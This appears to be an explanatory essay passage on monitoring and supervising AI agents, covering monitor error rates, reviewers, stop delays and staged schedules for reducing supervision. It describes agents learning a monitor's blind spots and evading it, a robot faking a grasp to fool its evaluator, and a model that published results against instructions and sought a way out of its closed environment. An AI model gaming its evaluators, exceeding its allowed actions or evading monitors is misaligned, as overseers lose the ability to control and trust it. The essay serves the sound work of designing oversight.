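Reviewing all million actions would take about 4,170 hours, so each of these monitors saves a lot of work. But if the misses are independent, an average of 0.5 missed catastrophes still means a 40% chance of at least one. That is far too high for an outcome that must never happen, so the designers would have to remove the agent's ability to cause it.

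The people who review the flags can also be the weaker part of the system. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better on the 9.5 catastrophes the monitor flags, they would stop about 1.3 of them, and about 8.7 of the original ten would go ahead. Reviewers might be more careful with a command they know a monitor has flagged, or they might grow careless because more than 99.9% of the flags are false.

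The designers could instead let the monitor block every flagged action without asking anyone. Only the 0.5 missed catastrophes would remain, but the monitor would also block 1% of the agent's legitimate actions. In a task of 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrongful block would be 63%. Such blocks are tolerable if the agent can usually finish the task another way.

A second monitor can reduce the false alarms. Suppose a fast first monitor flags 5% of harmless actions and misses 2% of catastrophic ones. A slower second monitor checks only the flagged actions, wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones and misses 3% of the catastrophic ones. Together they miss about 5% of catastrophic actions but flag only 500 of a million harmless ones, which people could review in about two hours. This calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. In practice, the second monitor will often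 repeat the first one's false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, 5,000 would remain.

All these figures depend on the miss rate, which designers can hardly learn from ordinary use. If an auditor read a random 10,000 of the actions that the monitor let through, the chance of finding a missed catastrophe would be about 0.5%. Designers therefore have to plant dangerous actions in a test environment and count how many the monitor catches. Catching all of 60 independent examples would support a miss rate below 5%. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Planted examples can only cover dangerous actions that someone has already thought of.

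### Unfamiliar actions and agents trained against the monitor

Distribution shift also affects monitors. If the hospital gives its supply agent access to the payment system, the agent's new actions may be unlike anything in the monitor's tests. The agent and the monitor can also fail together. If both run on the same language model, they may both accept a forged email about a supplier's new bank account.

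A monitor can also fail on a new kind of agent. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) studies probes that check a model's internal activity for a conflict between its true and stated goals. These probes fail on a model that believes its harmful behaviour is virtuous, because it has no conflict to detect. The paper also proves that when the beliefs are complex enough, no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than guessing. This result concerns probes of internal activity, so a monitor that reads the model's commands may still detect the harm.

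The agent can also change in response to the monitor. Suppose an agent could do harm in 100 equally likely ways and the monitor misses five of them. Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, it flags 950 and misses 50. The designers then train the agent with a penalty for every flag, until it uses the 95 detectable ways a thousand times less often. The monitor now flags about one attempt and still misses 50. Flags have fallen by 99.9%, but the miss rate has risen from 5% to 98%. If the agent switches to the undetected ways instead of giving up, it does more undetected harm than before.

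A fixed agent would not have changed its behaviour, so the measured 5% would have remained valid for the same tasks. Designers can cause the same problem without any penalty if they try many versions of an agent and keep the one with the fewest flags. One precaution is to reserve a separate monitor for measurement and never use it to train or choose the agent. OpenAI also observed that a persistent model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

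New human judgments help correct a monitor that an agent has learned to satisfy. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo discuss reward models, which learn to imitate people's evaluations and then score an agent in their place. These models can reduce the amount of human feedback needed, but in experiments where people stopped providing new feedback, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviours that still scored highly. Similarly, the Atari agent found a way to die that its Blocker did not prevent.

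### Stopping an agent and checking its actions beforehand

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this. When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as ended, and the servers that run the model refuse its next request. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions that the servers consult, and adds that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests by default.

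An agent that takes two actions a second can take 70 more in the 35 seconds between the decision to stop it and the stop itself. If an alert took 30 minutes and the teams then used their full 30 minutes to investigate, the agent could take 7,200 actions before that decision. In that case, stopping it faster would barely reduce the total. Letting the monitor pause a job without waiting for people would reduce it much more, and OpenAI's monitors can do this when the risk is high enough.

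Refusing further output also does not undo what the agent has already done, and it may not stop a program the agent has already started. With a physical machine, refusing output can itself be dangerous. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 35 metres before the commands stopped, so it needs a backup controller on board.

A monitor that checks actions beforehand stops the ones it recognises as dangerous, but the agent has to wait for each check. If each action takes half a second and each check takes two seconds, checking every action makes a task take five times as long. Checking only the riskiest 1% of actions adds 4% to the time.

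Designers can choose between the two by comparing times. Stopping an agent afterwards is enough if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible.

The supply agent's orders might pass this test, if the supplier accepts cancellations for a day. An email containing patients' names fails it, because nobody can recall it after it goes out. The monitor should check the email before it is sent and can review the orders afterwards. Designers who rely on stopping an agent also need to check that the stop worked. OpenAI's guide for developers warns that a successfully registered block does not confirm that the agent has stopped.

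### From supervision to delegation

Delegating a task means letting the agent decide how to do it without approval for each step. Tallinn and Ngo place this between using AI as a tool, where a person directs each operation, and full autonomy, where a system pursues its own goals. Their ideal delegate tries to do only what its user intends, within the scope of the task. It has no goals that last beyond the task, and it does not act against an explicit instruction to hold back, even if it believes it knows better.

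Tallinn and Ngo argue that delegates will remain trustworthy only if people continuously monitor and evaluate them. They want users to report misunderstandings, omissions and actions that nobody requested, and developers to use these reports in training. Developers could also penalise an agent for useful actions outside its task. It is easier to check whether an agent stays within its task than to judge the long-term consequences of its actions. For example, if the supply agent renegotiated a contract that the manager had never mentioned, the manager could object without working out whether the new terms would turn out well.

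User reports are especially useful for novel states, because they come from the tasks that agents face after deployment. A related method from OpenAI uses a reasoning model to look for signs in users' reactions that the agent failed them, even when the users have not noticed the failure. Both methods find problems after they happen, so they suit tasks in which the first failure can be repaired.

Tallinn and Ngo doubt that human evaluation will be enough in the long run. Experts already struggle to tell a blunder from a brilliant move when a computer plays chess or Go, and an agent can learn to please its evaluator instead of doing the task. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Tallinn and Ngo suggest using other AI systems as supervisors, for instance by having two systems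 argue opposite sides while a person judges. They consider such methods promising but speculative.

Before a hospital stops approving each step of a task, the agent should have a record of decisions made under close supervision, with enough independent cases to show that its error rate is below what the hospital can accept. Those cases should resemble the ones the agent will face. The worst error still possible should be repairable when it is discovered, and the hospital should have tested the remaining checks with planted errors. The supply agent's glove orders could meet these conditions within months, but its orders for a rare antidote might not meet them for years because there are so few.

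An organisation can set this out as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any trial-and-error training run of a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is easier to make for a narrow task with a long record than for a new model with unknown abilities.

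### A staged schedule for prescribing

An organisation can reduce supervision by a fixed schedule. Suppose that a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a physician's checks become lighter as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | Physician's check | What the check can do | Error rate still possible after no errors |
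|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Prevent an error | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Correct an error | About 0.6% |
| From 501 | Reviews a weekly sample | Correct an error in the sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column gives the 95% upper bounds, 3/100 (3%) and 3/500 (0.6%). They hold only if the physician notices every error. If the physician notices half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. The error count must also include proposals that the physician corrected before the patient received them, because good supervision would otherwise make the system look better than it is.

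Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm the errors cause. At that rate, up to 60 of every 10,000 patients could get a wrong prescription. That might be acceptable if most of these errors caused a rash or failed to clear someone's acne. The same record would not be enough to justify letting a system prescribe a drug that kills when the dose is wrong. Showing that such an error happens less than once in 100,000 patients would take about 300,000 cases without one. The short list of treatments therefore contributes at least as much to safety as the record from the first 500 patients.

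A schedule based on a fixed number of patients can also miss rare conditions. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 1% of patients are pregnant, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 include no pregnant patients. The first 500 would include about five, and five correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% in pregnant patients. A better schedule would require a minimum number of cases from each important group, or keep requiring a physician's approval for groups that are still rare in the record.

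### When to restore closer supervision

Weekly samples can show that performance has worsened, but only if someone decides in advance what result counts as a warning. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician checks a random 50, and full review returns if that sample contains two or more errors. If the true error rate is 0.6%, the rule triggers by chance in about 4% of weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, it triggers in 44% of weeks, so full review returns after a little over two weeks on average, by which time the system would have written nearly 70 wrong prescriptions. A larger sample would shorten the delay. The sample must be random, and the system should not be able to tell which decisions the physician will check.

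A single serious injury should bring back human approval of every prescription, even before the statistics show a problem. So should any sign that the agent has bypassed a limit, because its earlier good behaviour may have depended on that limit. If the monitor fails, humans should check the agent more closely or pause it until the monitor works again.

Changes to the agent or its task require a new record even if nothing has gone wrong. If the developers update the model or change the system to prevent an error, the count starts again from zero, because the 500 clean cases describe a system that the clinic no longer uses. A new drug on the list or a new group of patients affects only part of the task, so the clinic can return that part to the first stage and leave the rest where it is.

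OpenAI tightened and then loosened supervision of its long-running model. The company had limited the model to monitored internal use. In one failure, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added the monitor that reviews whole sequences. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt less often.

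A clinic can return to closer supervision only if someone is available to provide it. Reviewing 1,000 prescriptions a week at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is most of one physician's working time. A clinic that has given that physician other duties would have to pause the system until it finds another reviewer.
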